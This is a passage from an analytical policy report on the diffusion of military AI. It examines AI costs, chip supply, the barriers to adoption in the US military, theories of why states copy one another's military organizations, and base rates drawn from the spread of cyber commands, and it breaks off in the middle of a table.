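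### The falling price of AI and the limited supply of chips

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, reached that figure for the research group Epoch AI by tracking the cheapest way to hit set scores on five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They report that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on an exam of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and that less than 18 months later another OpenAI model matched it for about four hundredths of a cent. That 750-fold drop is far steeper than the average they found.

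In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a slower price decline of fivefold to tenfold a year. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed on a benchmark by the lowest market price, so their estimate includes the long chains of reasoning that newer models produce. The difference hardly matters to a defence ministry. Suppose an intelligence analysis job costs $10 million a year with today's best model. Two years later, the same quality of work would cost $400,000 a year if prices fall fivefold annually, and about $59,000 if they fall thirteenfold.

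But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models are bigger and reason for longer. A military can get what was excellent performance two years ago for very little, but its bill may rise if it always wants the newest model. The exams used to measure performance are also civilian, and a high physics score is weak evidence that a model can pick out a tank through smoke.

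Open-weight models widen access further because anyone with suitable computers can run the published model. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open models were most of the best-value options at low and middle cost on one science benchmark, while closed models led at the high end. Chinese developers heavily favor open-weight models, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost closed.

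Open models also appeal to militaries because the supplier cannot take them back. Google declined to renew its Maven contract after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of Anthropic's models in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A small state on poor terms with Washington has more reason than the Pentagon to worry about losing a supplier.

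Chips still favour the leaders in this forecast. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. The article argues for keeping American export controls, so it is likely to stress the gap.

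Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 over the same period. Smuggling helps China a little, and trade data summarized by Stewart suggest that about $3 billion of chips reached it through Malaysia.

A chip shortage limits states that want to train their own leading models or run AI agents in enormous numbers, but it barely affects a ministry that wants forty people and a good model on a secure server. So for general language and image models, the commercial version of Horowitz's forecast has largely come true, and the computing barrier he worried about is now mainly a problem for the most ambitious states.

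### Why cheap access may not level anything

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, reply directly to Horowitz. They accept that AI is like electricity but think he draws the wrong conclusion from it. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that they keep improving, find uses almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefits only after people change the systems around them. To use electricity, an army needed electricians, standards, spare parts and factories as well as dynamos, and it got most of these from the civilian economy. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect the benefits of AI to be broad but late, and to go mostly to militaries backed by strong civilian industry.

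The evidence comes from a comparison of Britain and Russia up to the First World War. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and subsidized firms, and in 1904 it was the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers, and the war cut off the imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army had so little signalling equipment and skill that the Germans could learn its marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russians. British radio intelligence, which could draw on the country's best electrical engineers, tracked German communications at sea.

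Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which had few civilian uses, to test whether Russia had fallen behind Britain simply because it was poor or its officers disliked new technology. Russia stayed fairly close to Britain in submarines. It entered World War I with 18 diesel-electric boats and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912.

The design is clever, but it compares only two countries. A poor state can also assign its few good engineers to a few submarines, so general poverty would predict much the same pattern. Ding and Dafoe could fairly answer that this is what they mean by needing a wide base of skills. The two explanations are hard to separate with a single case.

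Ding and Dafoe's timetable is easier to dispute. They calculate that if AI follows electricity, the long wait could last until around the 2050s. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI's price is falling 54 times faster than electricity's did in the century up to 1973, but price is not always the obstacle. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. A better reason to doubt the 2050s date is that AI models now write software, including the software that adapts a general model to a particular job, whereas dynamos never did electricians' work. This could shrink the skill base a military needs, though nobody knows by how much.

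Much of the disagreement over how fast military AI will spread disappears when the question is about organizations. A ministry can open an AI office in the first year of a general-purpose technology and get nothing useful from it for twenty years. Horowitz's account of fast spread better predicts how many offices will exist, while Ding and Dafoe's account of slow spread better predicts what those offices will add in a war.

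*Diffusion Requirements of Military AI* (Bayer 2023), a bachelor's thesis that builds on the Gillis' work, also criticizes the money measure for assuming that a state which spends enough will get the innovation. Bayer separates the difficulty of building the technology from the difficulty of absorbing it, and counts infrastructure as part of absorbing it. Data are the obvious example for AI. The manager of a US Army programme for supplying AI said in 2024 that the Army's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. An army cannot buy its own records in good order from a supplier, so the scores below count the work of organizing and labelling them as organizational change.

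Dependence on companies also makes military AI harder to control. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a state gets the best technology but the least control over it when it leaves private experts alone, and loses some of their expertise when it tightens control. They trace the United States through four arrangements in recent decades, in turn: joint projects with firms, light rules, attempts to build the skills in-house, and strict regulation. None of these resolved the trade-off, so an analyst should expect governments to reorganize their AI offices often.

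### Eight barriers in the US military

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026, Carnegie Endowment) is the closest look at what absorbing AI involves. Steckler drew on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with defence officials, members of the Ukrainian forces, company staff and academics. He grouped the obstacles into technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. His test case is the autonomous drone, which he considers among the hardest applications.

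The method is good at finding barriers. It cannot measure them, so Steckler does not estimate how many months of delay each one adds. He also studied only one military, which has more established practices to change than most.

Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market, and the United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. American rules limit Chinese parts in weapons, which one manufacturer said makes building a drone in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". Ukraine and Russia buy Chinese parts. A Ukrainian producer with a British partner came first in a Pentagon competition for cheap attack drones.

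The Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative in 2023 and promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were a flying munition that costs about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. Its money came through the existing services, which insisted on their usual contracts and chose the aircraft by committee. This supports Bayer's complaint, since a lack of money was not the main problem. But the organizational barrier can be overcome. SpektreWorks, a tiny firm, reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed drone on a $30 million contract signed in summer 2025, and the American military was using the result in combat within a year.

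**Training.** Operators of the US Army's larger drones need at least a year of schooling. A new Army course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, though Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Autonomy should reduce the training needed, and it has begun to in Ukraine. Guidance modules there cost as little as $300, and AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

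In Iraq in 2006, Army crews paired Apache helicopters with drones, and their commander said the pairing raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make such teams permanent with an ageing drone called the Shadow, which could not fly in weather that Apaches handled easily. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the pairing. Steckler concludes that the military tends to add new machines to old ways of fighting and then refuses to abandon choices that aren't working.

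Software did much better. Image recognition in Maven raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude, a language model, raised it to 5,000. Horowitz was right about Maven, but software still met resistance in a fighting unit. In 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis, an American warship captain delayed installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

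Steckler expects a major war to lower most of these barriers but not all. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from between one and two years to as little as two weeks, and it could accept the risk because a failed drone is cheap to abandon. In the scoring procedure, a serious threat raises a state's own score for change, but it does not supply factories or trained crews, so Steckler doubts that a country can wait for the war to begin.

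### The scores

The table uses the 1-to-3 scale from the previous section, where 3 is the most demanding. Operational commands get two rows because running analysis software and flying autonomous drones cost very different amounts. Ranges are in brackets. The last column shows how many of nine hypothetical kinds of state could adopt, with one kind for each combination of a money score and a change score.

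| Body | Money needed | Change needed | Reasons | Main doubt | States able to adopt, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating office | 1 (1) | 1 (1–2) | Needs staff and bought or open models; no commander loses a unit | Services may fight over data and budgets | 9 (6–9) |
| Operational command, software only | 1 (1–2) | 2 (2–3) | Civilian industry supplies the models; the command needs new specialists and careers | Cost of secure networks and usable data | 6 (2–6) |
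| Operational command, autonomous drones | 2 (1–3) | 2 (2–3) | Needs mass production, new training and new supply chains | Access to Chinese parts; how much autonomy works under jamming | 4 (1–6) |
| Separate service | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | Needs its own schools, recruits and equipment; takes money and rank from older services | Very few comparable cases | 2 (1–4) |

The drone row is an example of how the financial cost scores were set. A drone command starts at 2, drops to 1 because civilian industry makes most of the parts, and returns to 2 for a state that will not or cannot buy from China. A state that buys Chinese parts freely should use 1, and one that wants large uncrewed jets should use 3.

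The rich, rigid navy from the previous section scores 3 for money and 1 for change. It can open a coordinating office, but it is one point short of a software or drone command and two short of a separate service. A poor but flexible military, with 1 for money and 3 for change, can open the office and the software command, and can add the drone command if it buys Chinese parts. On these scores, AI is easier for the second state to adopt than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons were.

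The cost scores are more reliable than the disruption scores, as they were for earlier innovations. Confidence is highest for the coordinating office, which six of the nine kinds of state could adopt even under the pessimistic score. It is lowest for the separate service, whose scores rest mostly on analogy with cyber and drone services. Some kinds of state are more common than others, so six out of nine does not mean two-thirds of countries.

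None of the four rows describes a military that rebuilds itself around AI. Buying software usually speeds up an existing job. With Maven, the same staff chose targets by much the same process, only faster, and the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. Steckler points out that this produced neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting.

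Reorganizing means deciding who commands the machines, who keeps them out of the way of helicopters and artillery, who charges and moves thousands of batteries, and which officers get promoted for these skills. It also means writing rules of engagement for autonomous weapons, which the American military has not yet done. Pilots told Steckler that permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A drone that finds its target in a second still needs the same human approval to fire, however cheap its software has become.

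Such a reorganization would score 3 for change and at least 2 for money, and a state could attempt it without creating any new body. A state could also found a separate AI service and leave its army fighting as before. Contracts and new organizations are therefore poor evidence of reorganization. Cancelling equipment is better evidence, and reorganizations often stall at that step. For more than a decade, the US Air Force has wanted to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on one better suited to electronic warfare, but committees in Congress have repeatedly stopped it.

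## Tracing who copies whom

Nearly every state could afford a small AI office, so capacity does little to predict which will open one next. That depends on which states want one and whose example they see.

Political scientists call the deliberate copying of another state's organization or practice *emulation*, and they disagree about why states do it. A government may fear a rival, want to copy whatever just won a war, or want its forces to look like those of a modern state. An ally may also supply the plans, the training and part of the money. Each explanation implies a different set of likely adopters.

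### Copying out of fear

The best-known explanation is Kenneth Waltz's neorealism, which traces what states do to the dangers of a world with no government above them. Taliaferro (2006) sums up the neorealist view in *State building for future wars*. Competition pushes states to balance against threats and to emulate other states, and those that do neither risk elimination. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, points out that innovation is hard and risky, so states can keep up with fewer resources by imitating a proven practice. Biddle (2004) writes in *The Diffusion of Military Technology and Ideas* that realists expect states to converge on one best practice most strongly in military matters, where the penalty for doing things badly is most severe.

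If this is right, the most threatened states copy first, they copy the most successful military, and their copies look alike.

Resende-Santos (2007) extended the theory with archival work on Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which all set out to imitate the German army. According to a book review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the three countries admired Prussia's army for defeating France in 1870–71 and copied it because they feared one another. They had already taken their naval practices from Britain. Chile began copying the German army about a decade before Argentina. In *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, Resende-Santos describes how Argentina relied on its old army in the meantime, and not for lack of money. In 1896 the Argentine war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that "it is no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past".

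For each adoption, an analyst should record both the state that prompted it and the state that supplied the design, because they may differ. Argentina, for example, feared Chile but copied Germany. A South-East Asian navy worried about Chinese drone boats may well send its officers to the United States to learn how to run its own.

Argentina's ten-year wait doesn't fit Waltz's theory well. Taliaferro accepts that states often copy late or unevenly, and he attributes this partly to how well a government can draw resources from its society. That doesn't obviously explain Argentina's delay, since a lack of money didn't cause it.

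### Copying the winner

*Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) defines learning as adoption that responds to how well a policy worked elsewhere. Militaries get much of their evidence about what works from wars, often wars fought by others. Prussia borrowed heavily from Napoleon after he crushed its army in 1806, France borrowed from Prussia after 1870, and Russia set up a drone service after Ukraine did. States also borrow after winning, as Chile did when it hired German instructors just after beating Bolivia and Peru.

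If states learn from war, there should be a burst of adoption in the years after the fighting, even among states that are not rivals. They may still copy different things. In 1870 Prussia had mass conscription, a general staff and good use of railways, and foreign observers could not tell from its victory alone which of these had been decisive.

### Copying what looks modern

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. Some give in to pressure from those they depend on. Others imitate because they don't know what works, or grow alike because they hire people with the same kind of schooling. Theo Farrell applied this argument to armies, using the example of Ireland, which fought for independence with guerrillas and then built a small conventional army on British lines that it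 could not afford to equip properly.

Emily Goldman's *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) examines why states respond so differently to the same innovation. States learn about it through the innovator's demonstrations and through cross-border social networks, which do not necessarily match the pattern of threats between states.

Maggetti and Gilardi use the word emulation only for this kind of copying, in which a policy's acceptability matters more than its results. In this report, emulation means any deliberate copying, so "copying for legitimacy" is a clearer name for this kind. They note that when a radical policy is new, its advocates have to make the case for it, but once it is widely accepted, opponents have to explain why their country should be the exception. The reasons governments give for adopting a policy should therefore get thinner as more countries adopt it.

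A showy new command does not prove this motive. Governments may also display a cyber unit to deter attackers, according to an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, and the publicity would look the same.

### Help from allies

Alliance transfer is the spread of an innovation through shared standards, training, equipment or pressure. Neads (2021), in *Rival principals and shrewd agents*, describes military assistance as a way for donors to export their own way of war. Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, explains why both sides might want such transfers in cyber defence. A weakly defended partner makes the whole alliance more vulnerable, so the capable ally has a reason to help. The partner finds accepting help easier than building a capability alone, and may also fear that an ally disappointed with its cyber defences will abandon it in a conventional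 war.

NATO has many ways to spread cyber defence practices among its members. *Cyber Defence in NATO Countries* (Marrone and Sabatino, 2021) lists cyber goals in the alliance's defence planning since 2012, a 2016 pledge under which members assess their own progress, schools in Portugal and Germany, and regular exercises, one of which had more than a thousand participants in 2019. The major members still organize cyber defence differently. The United States, Britain and France take a more active approach, while Germany and Spain take a more defensive one. NATO's efforts seem to have done more to get members to work on cyber defence than to make their approaches alike.

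Training can also fail to transfer much. *Imitation Game* (Laksmana 2019) compares Indonesia during the Cold War with Japan between 1868 and 1912. The Indonesian military employed thousands of American-trained officers, but its organization and doctrine did not become American. Only about 16 percent of 677 Indonesian army generals had any American education or training, and Laksmana found no significant link between such training and a successful career. In Japan, roughly half of 684 generals and admirals had a background in Western studies, and those who did were more likely to retire at the top ranks.

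Laksmana gives two main reasons. Washington used training to counter communism and was not trying to remake the Indonesian army, whereas Japan hired its foreign instructors under commercial contracts and could control what it took from them. Japan's military also promoted on merit, so officers who understood the new methods rose far enough to impose them. An analyst can check this for AI by following the careers of officers who return from foreign AI courses. If they go back to their old regiments and their careers stall, the country has received training but has probably not copied much.

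### What the data on allies show

Kostyuk's study of military cyber capacity from 2000 to 2018 finds robust support for the influence of allies, and Kostyuk argues that threats alone cannot explain the pattern. Kirisci and Haskologlu (2025) offer a rival explanation that does not depend on allies. They think military professionalism can determine whether a country succeeds in building cyber capacity, and that even a well-funded force may struggle without it.

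In a companion study, *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion*, Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024) collected each state's first national cybersecurity strategy from 1999 to 2018. Of the 160 states in the data, 17 had a strategy by the end of 2010 and 97 had one by the end of 2018.

They used a Cox model, which estimates how various factors change a state's hazard. The hazard is the chance that a state which has not yet adopted does so in a given period. In its basic form,

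hazard of state i in year t = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where x is a factor such as how many of a state's allies have already adopted, β is its estimated weight, and h₀(t) is a baseline that all states share. The hazard ratio is e^β. A ratio of 1.25 means that one more unit of x raises the hazard by a quarter, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. Kostyuk and Sidorova measured the factors below in standard deviations, and they controlled for democracy and internet use.

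| Factor | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of international organizations | 1.33 | 1.18–1.59 |
| Strategies adopted by allies | 1.25 | 1.06–1.47 |
| Strategies adopted by adversaries | 1.03 | 0.90–1.18 |
| Large cyber campaigns suffered | 1.03 | 0.93–1.15 |
| Strategies adopted by states with the same language | 1.01 | 0.90–1.13 |
| Strategies adopted by states with a similar colonial past | 0.86 | 0.73–1.00 |

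When Kostyuk and Sidorova put their main explanations into one model, only the ratios for international organizations (1.24) and allies (1.26) were clearly above 1.

The effects are modest. The final sample has 94 adoptions in 2,470 country-years, or about 3.8 percent a year. Raising that rate by a quarter gives about 4.8 percent. If the rate stays constant, the chance of adopting within ten years rises from roughly 32 percent to 39 percent. Internet use matters far more, with a ratio of about 2.2, so it alone would probably predict adoption better than alliances alone.

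The ally effect is also fragile. It falls to 1.17 once the model includes NATO membership, and the interval (0.98 to 1.41) then includes 1. Controlling for the distance between capitals weakens it about as much. The ally measure's median equals its minimum, so at least half the country-years have the lowest value, and the estimate depends heavily on the rest.

The flat results for threat are weak evidence against Waltz, for a similar reason. The data include only large, known campaigns, so most country-years have no recorded attack. The baseline h₀(t) also absorbs the effect of anything that frightens every government at once, such as the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia, so the model can't detect a lesson that the whole world learned from the same event.

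States tend to choose allies like themselves, so two allies may adopt similar strategies because they were already alike, without either influencing the other. This problem affects every study of this kind. Kostyuk and Sidorova concede that observational data cannot separate such similarity from diffusion, and the same doubt applies to the diffusion variable in Blessing's model of cyber forces.

A strategy is also only a document. The ratios are more useful for predicting which states will publish a national AI strategy than which will set up a command.

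### Latin American commands that came before their capabilities

Solar (2020), in *Cybersecurity and cyber defence in the emerging democracies*, looked mainly at six Latin American countries. Brazil moved first: its 2008 defence strategy made cyber a national security priority, and it then set up a military cyber defence command. According to Solar, Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela followed Brazil's example, and the region's cyber centres and commands emulate those of richer states.

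The substance lagged behind. In 2016 the Inter-American Development Bank and the Organization of American States (OAS) rated Brazil's cyber defence strategy "established", but rated those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico only "formative", a lower grade. In 2015, more than half of the region's governments reported that their budgets for protecting critical infrastructure had not risen in the past year. Solar cites two OAS specialists who say that the organization helped eleven countries with their national strategies between 2011 and 2018, but that governments did not provide matching funds for career specialists. According to Kostyuk and Sidorova, Jamaica drafted its first strategy with the OAS during a two-day event in Kingston.

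This looks like states copying a command's form before its function, as the legitimacy theory predicts. It could also be a slow start, since even a new command with sincere backers would score badly in its first few years. Scores from a decade later would help distinguish these explanations. If a command still has the organization chart and the title but no specialists, legitimacy is the better explanation.

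Kostyuk and Sidorova estimate that, despite all that help, OAS members had about half the adoption hazard of otherwise similar states, with a hazard ratio of 0.52. The most likely reason is that the OAS directs its help to countries that are already behind, so the ratio probably doesn't mean that the help slowed adoption.

### Telling the channels apart

Scholars are not good at tracing how policies spread. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on the subject and found that researchers often used the same evidence for different mechanisms. Similarity between two states served as a sign of competition 13 times, of copying for legitimacy 12 times and of learning six times. They advise measuring one mechanism well rather than several badly. Starke (2013) argues in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion* that case studies can help identify diffusion and tell its mechanisms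 apart, which suits an analyst who has only a handful of AI bodies to explain and cannot build a large dataset.

The table gives what each channel would lead an analyst to expect.

| Evidence | Fear of a rival | Lesson of a war | Legitimacy | Help from allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a rival's announcement or exercise | A burst within a few years of a war | Late in a wave, when most peers have one | After a training mission, aid deal or alliance target |
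| Structure | Like the leading military's, in its working parts | Like the winner's, in the parts that seemed decisive | Like a prestigious model's in name and chart, with few staff | Like the ally's wherever the two must work together |
| Foreign advisers | Hired, often under paid contracts | Observers sent to the war | Consultants and conference contacts | The ally's officers, often at the ally's expense |
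| Equipment | Copies and countermeasures | Whatever won | Little | The ally's systems |
| Official justification | Names a threat | Names a battle | "Modern", "leading" | Working with allies |

Timing is easy to observe but rarely shows who copied whom, because wars, rival announcements and aid programmes often come in the same few years. Official justifications are even weaker evidence, since a government picks the reason that suits its audience. Advisers and equipment are harder to fake, and they leave records, such as contracts and delivery notices, that do not depend on anyone's account of motives.

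Structural resemblance does not always show who copied whom. By the 1880s the German and French armies had copied each other for so long that a South American general staff could look like both. Odd details that serve no function are better evidence, because two states are unlikely to arrive at them separately. Vocabulary is a good place to look for borrowing. After Russia issued its Doctrine of Information Security in 2000, Belarus, Uzbekistan and Ukraine all wrote laws or doctrines around "information security", a broader idea than cybersecurity that can include protecting people from information itself. Vocabulary shows where an idea came from but not whether anything changed in practice. British doctrine now makes heavy use of "multi-domain", a term that the US Army popularized, and *Sources of military change*, by Morgan-Owen, Fox and Gould, sets out to assess whether reform in Britain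 matches the language.

### Colombia's cyber command, read several ways

Colombia passed a law against computer crime in 2009 and formed a partnership with the OAS, which led the government to ask the defence ministry to take charge of cyber policy. A national policy followed in 2011. The armed forces also have a Joint Cyber Command, made up of army, navy and air force units.

Colombia's cyber command is structured differently from Brazil's, which is some evidence that Colombia didn't copy it. Brazil's was under the army when Blessing classified it, while Colombia's combines three services, as US Cyber Command does. But three services that each have a cyber unit might well form a joint command without copying anyone. The resemblance to US Cyber Command is at most slight evidence that Colombia followed an American model rather than a Brazilian one.

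There is little evidence that fear of a rival drove Colombia's policy. Venezuela, the obvious candidate, has its own joint cyber directorate, but Russian cyber specialists reportedly arrived to support its forces only in March 2019, eight years after Colombia's policy. If the two countries were watching each other at all, Venezuela looks more like the follower.

Lessons from war may not explain Colombia's 2011 policy. Colombia began work on it soon after the attacks on Estonia and the 2008 attacks on Georgia, but many other countries began similar work then, and nearly every government had seen the same news. Hackers later linked to the group Anonymous attacked Colombia's own defence ministry, but police arrested them in 2012, so the attack may have come too late to shape the policy.

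The legitimacy explanation rests on Colombia's low score in 2016 and on a policy from that year that promised "cyber autonomy for the Colombian state" while other countries were still helping to train its specialists. But Colombia's efforts are not only for show, since its war college teaches a master's programme with simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and its police run a separate centre that responds to cybercrime.

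Outside help fits the order of events best, because the OAS partnership came before the decision to put the defence ministry in charge. The statistics support this explanation less well. In the model that includes OAS membership, each standard deviation of adoption among allies multiplies the hazard of adoption by 1.22, but OAS membership multiplies it by 0.52. Colombia would have needed about 3.3 standard deviations more adoption among its allies to have the same hazard as a similar state outside the OAS.

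Colombia may instead have given the job to its defence ministry without copying anyone, because six decades of war against the FARC guerrillas had accustomed its military and police to working together. The war probably explains why the ministry got the job, and the OAS partnership probably explains the timing.

A forecast of AI bodies in the region depends on which explanation the analyst accepts. If outside help drives adoption, the analyst should follow the training calendars of the OAS and US Southern Command, and expect adoption to slow when Washington cuts funding. If legitimacy drives it, governments will keep creating coordinating offices without that funding, but many of these offices will never have more than a decree and a director. Rivalry may well matter more for armed drones than it did for cyber defence, and in that case the event to watch for would be the creation of a Venezuelan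 drone command.

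## Setting a base rate from the spread of cyber forces

To estimate how many states will copy one another in a given year, analysts usually start with a base rate, meaning how often states took a similar step in the past. Battleships and nuclear weapons are poor guides because they cost far more than an AI office. Cyber forces are a closer match, and Blessing recorded when each one appeared, so an analyst can calculate a yearly rate.

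### From 7 militaries to 61

Blessing's database covers the 172 members of the United Nations that have an active military, month by month from 2000 to 2018. Seven of them already had a cyber force in 2000: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand. The total rose to only 10 by 2007, then climbed quickly to 25 in 2010 and 61 in 2018, or about 35 percent of the 172.

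The table adds up Blessing's nine types by their scale of command.

| Scale of command | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinated | 7 | 8 | 22 | 26 | 23 |
| Sub-unified | 0 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Unified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| All cyber forces | 7 | 8 | 25 | 48 | 61 |

Of the 54 states that created a first cyber force after 2000, 39 started small by giving the work to an existing command or unit, usually in signals or military intelligence. By 2018, none of the 61 states that had created a cyber force had gone back to having none, and no unified command had lost its rank. This record may miss a few reversals, because governments seldom announce that a unit has become inactive.

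Of the 17 states with unified cyber commands, ten went straight there from their first unit, three started with a unified command, and only four passed through a stage in between. Blessing puts the average time to a unified command at 196 months, more than sixteen years, but at least eight of the 17 had no cyber force in 2007. He evidently counts from January 2000, so the average includes years when states had no cyber force and is a bad estimate of how long a new unit takes to become a command.

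On the three rungs used for AI bodies, 59 of the 61 cyber forces in 2018 were operational commands and two, those of China and Germany, were separate services. The number of services has barely grown since. Singapore founded a Digital and Intelligence Service in 2022, but in April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force and moved the cyber troops to a new Cyberspace Force that ranks below the services. *Unpacking Ukraine’s Future Cyber and Space Forces* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine's parliament approved a bill for an independent cyber service in October 2025, but a bill alone counts only as an announcement.

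### The yearly rate

Between 2007 and 2018, 51 states created a first cyber force. Over the same years the number without one fell from about 161 to 111. Adding up the years that each of these states spent without a cyber force gives roughly 1,500 state-years, so

annual hazard ≈ 51 / 1,500 ≈ 3.4 percent

At that rate, a state without a cyber force has about a 29 percent chance of creating one within ten years. Blessing's growth figure of 2.7 percent a year instead measures the yearly rise in the share of all militaries that have a cyber force.

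Starting the count in 2000 lowers the rate to about 2.1 percent, because it adds seven years in which only three states adopted cyber forces. Choosing between the two rates for AI requires judging whether the early period of slow adoption has already ended.

The rate was nearly steady once the wave began, at about 3.3 percent a year from 2007 to 2010, 3.4 percent from 2010 to 2015 and 3.7 percent from 2015 to 2018. The S-curve equation fits this poorly because it sets each holdout's yearly chance of adopting at r × A / N, which rises in proportion to A, the number of adopters.

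An analyst can fit an S-curve through just two of Blessing's counts. The logarithm of adopters divided by holdouts rises by r every year, so with all 172 militaries as the ceiling

r = [ln(61/111) − ln(10/162)] / 11 ≈ 0.20

The curve reaches half of all militaries when the logarithm reaches zero, in about 2021, three years after the last count. But it also implies that the yearly chance of a military without a cyber force creating one rose from about 1.2 percent in 2007 to 7.1 percent in 2018, which did not happen. The table compares this curve with one that has a lower ceiling and with a constant rate of 3.4 percent a year.

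| Year | Blessing's count | S-curve, ceiling 172 | S-curve, ceiling 75 | Flat 3.4 percent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2010 | 25 | 17 | 21 | 26 |
| 2015 | 48 | 40 | 48 | 49 |
| 2018 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 2022 | none | 94 | 70 | 75 |
| Half of 172 adopt by | | 2021 | never | 2025 |

All three methods use the 2007 and 2018 counts as inputs, so only 2010 and 2015 test them. In both years, the flat rate comes within one state of the actual count, while the S-curve with the full ceiling is eight states too low. A ceiling of 75 does better, which would mean that most of the militaries still without a cyber force in 2018 were never going to create one.

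Cyber forces may have spread by copying even though the adoption rate stayed flat, with holdouts no likelier to adopt when they could see 50 examples than when they could see 15. The keenest states adopt first, leaving those with less money or interest. Each new example could therefore have had more influence while the remaining states became harder to persuade. These effects would cancel out, and totals alone can't separate them.

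Counts made since 2018 don't settle which projection was right. The London think tank Chatham House cites a 2022 study that found 37 states with cyber units or commands, far below all three projections and below Blessing's total for 2018. No state in his data had ever abolished its cyber force, so the lower count almost certainly comes from a different definition. Blessing had 38 sub-unified and unified forces in 2018, and a count that left out small units inside older commands would come close to that. If the 2022 study counted this way, the number of dedicated commands hardly grew in four years, and the 2021 date looks much too early. But the study's counting method is a guess, so the 2021 date remains unconfirmed and the S-curve is best kept as the fast case in a forecast.

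Two other datasets give similar yearly rates, though each counts something a little different.

| Source | What counts as adopting | Adoptions | State-years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing, 2000–2018 | First cyber force | 54 | about 2,620 | 2.1% |
| Blessing, 2007–2018 | First cyber force | 51 | about 1,490 | 3.4% |
| Kirisci and Haskologlu, 2000–2018 | A new cybersecurity duty for the defence ministry | about 92 | 2,526 | 3.6% |
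| Craig, 95 countries that suffered cyberattacks | A military unit for network operations | 51 | 1,235 | 4.1% |

*How Does Military Professionalization Affect Cyber Capacity Development?*, by Kirisci and Haskologlu, uses dates from data collected by Kostyuk. The event in their study is easier to achieve than Blessing's, because a ministry can accept a new duty without creating a unit, and it happened about 1.7 times as often over the same years. A coordinating office for AI is likewise easier to create than a command, so its base rate should probably be at the upper end of this range or above it.

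### Which militaries moved sooner

A base rate averages over militaries that differ widely. Blessing used survival models to see which militaries moved sooner through five stages, from having no cyber force to having a unified command. He dropped 17 countries, mostly because their forces were tiny or their data were missing. The other 155 made 89 moves between stages.

One of Blessing's models estimates a single set of effects for all 89 moves. The other, a multistate model, estimates separate effects for different moves, so a large army can be quick to create a cyber force without also being quick to expand it. Only the move from no force to a first force short of a unified command happened often enough, 51 times, to support separate estimates. (The hazard calculation also uses 51 adoptions, but it leaves out three of these from before 2007 and adds three that began with a unified command.)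 Statisticians usually want at least five to ten events for each factor in a statistical model, so Blessing's seven changes of organizational model and four moves from a middle stage to a unified command are too few to estimate the effects of several factors.

These are the effects on first adoption, recalculated from his published coefficients.

| Factor | Coefficient | Change in the factor | Effect on the yearly chance |
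|---|---|---|---|
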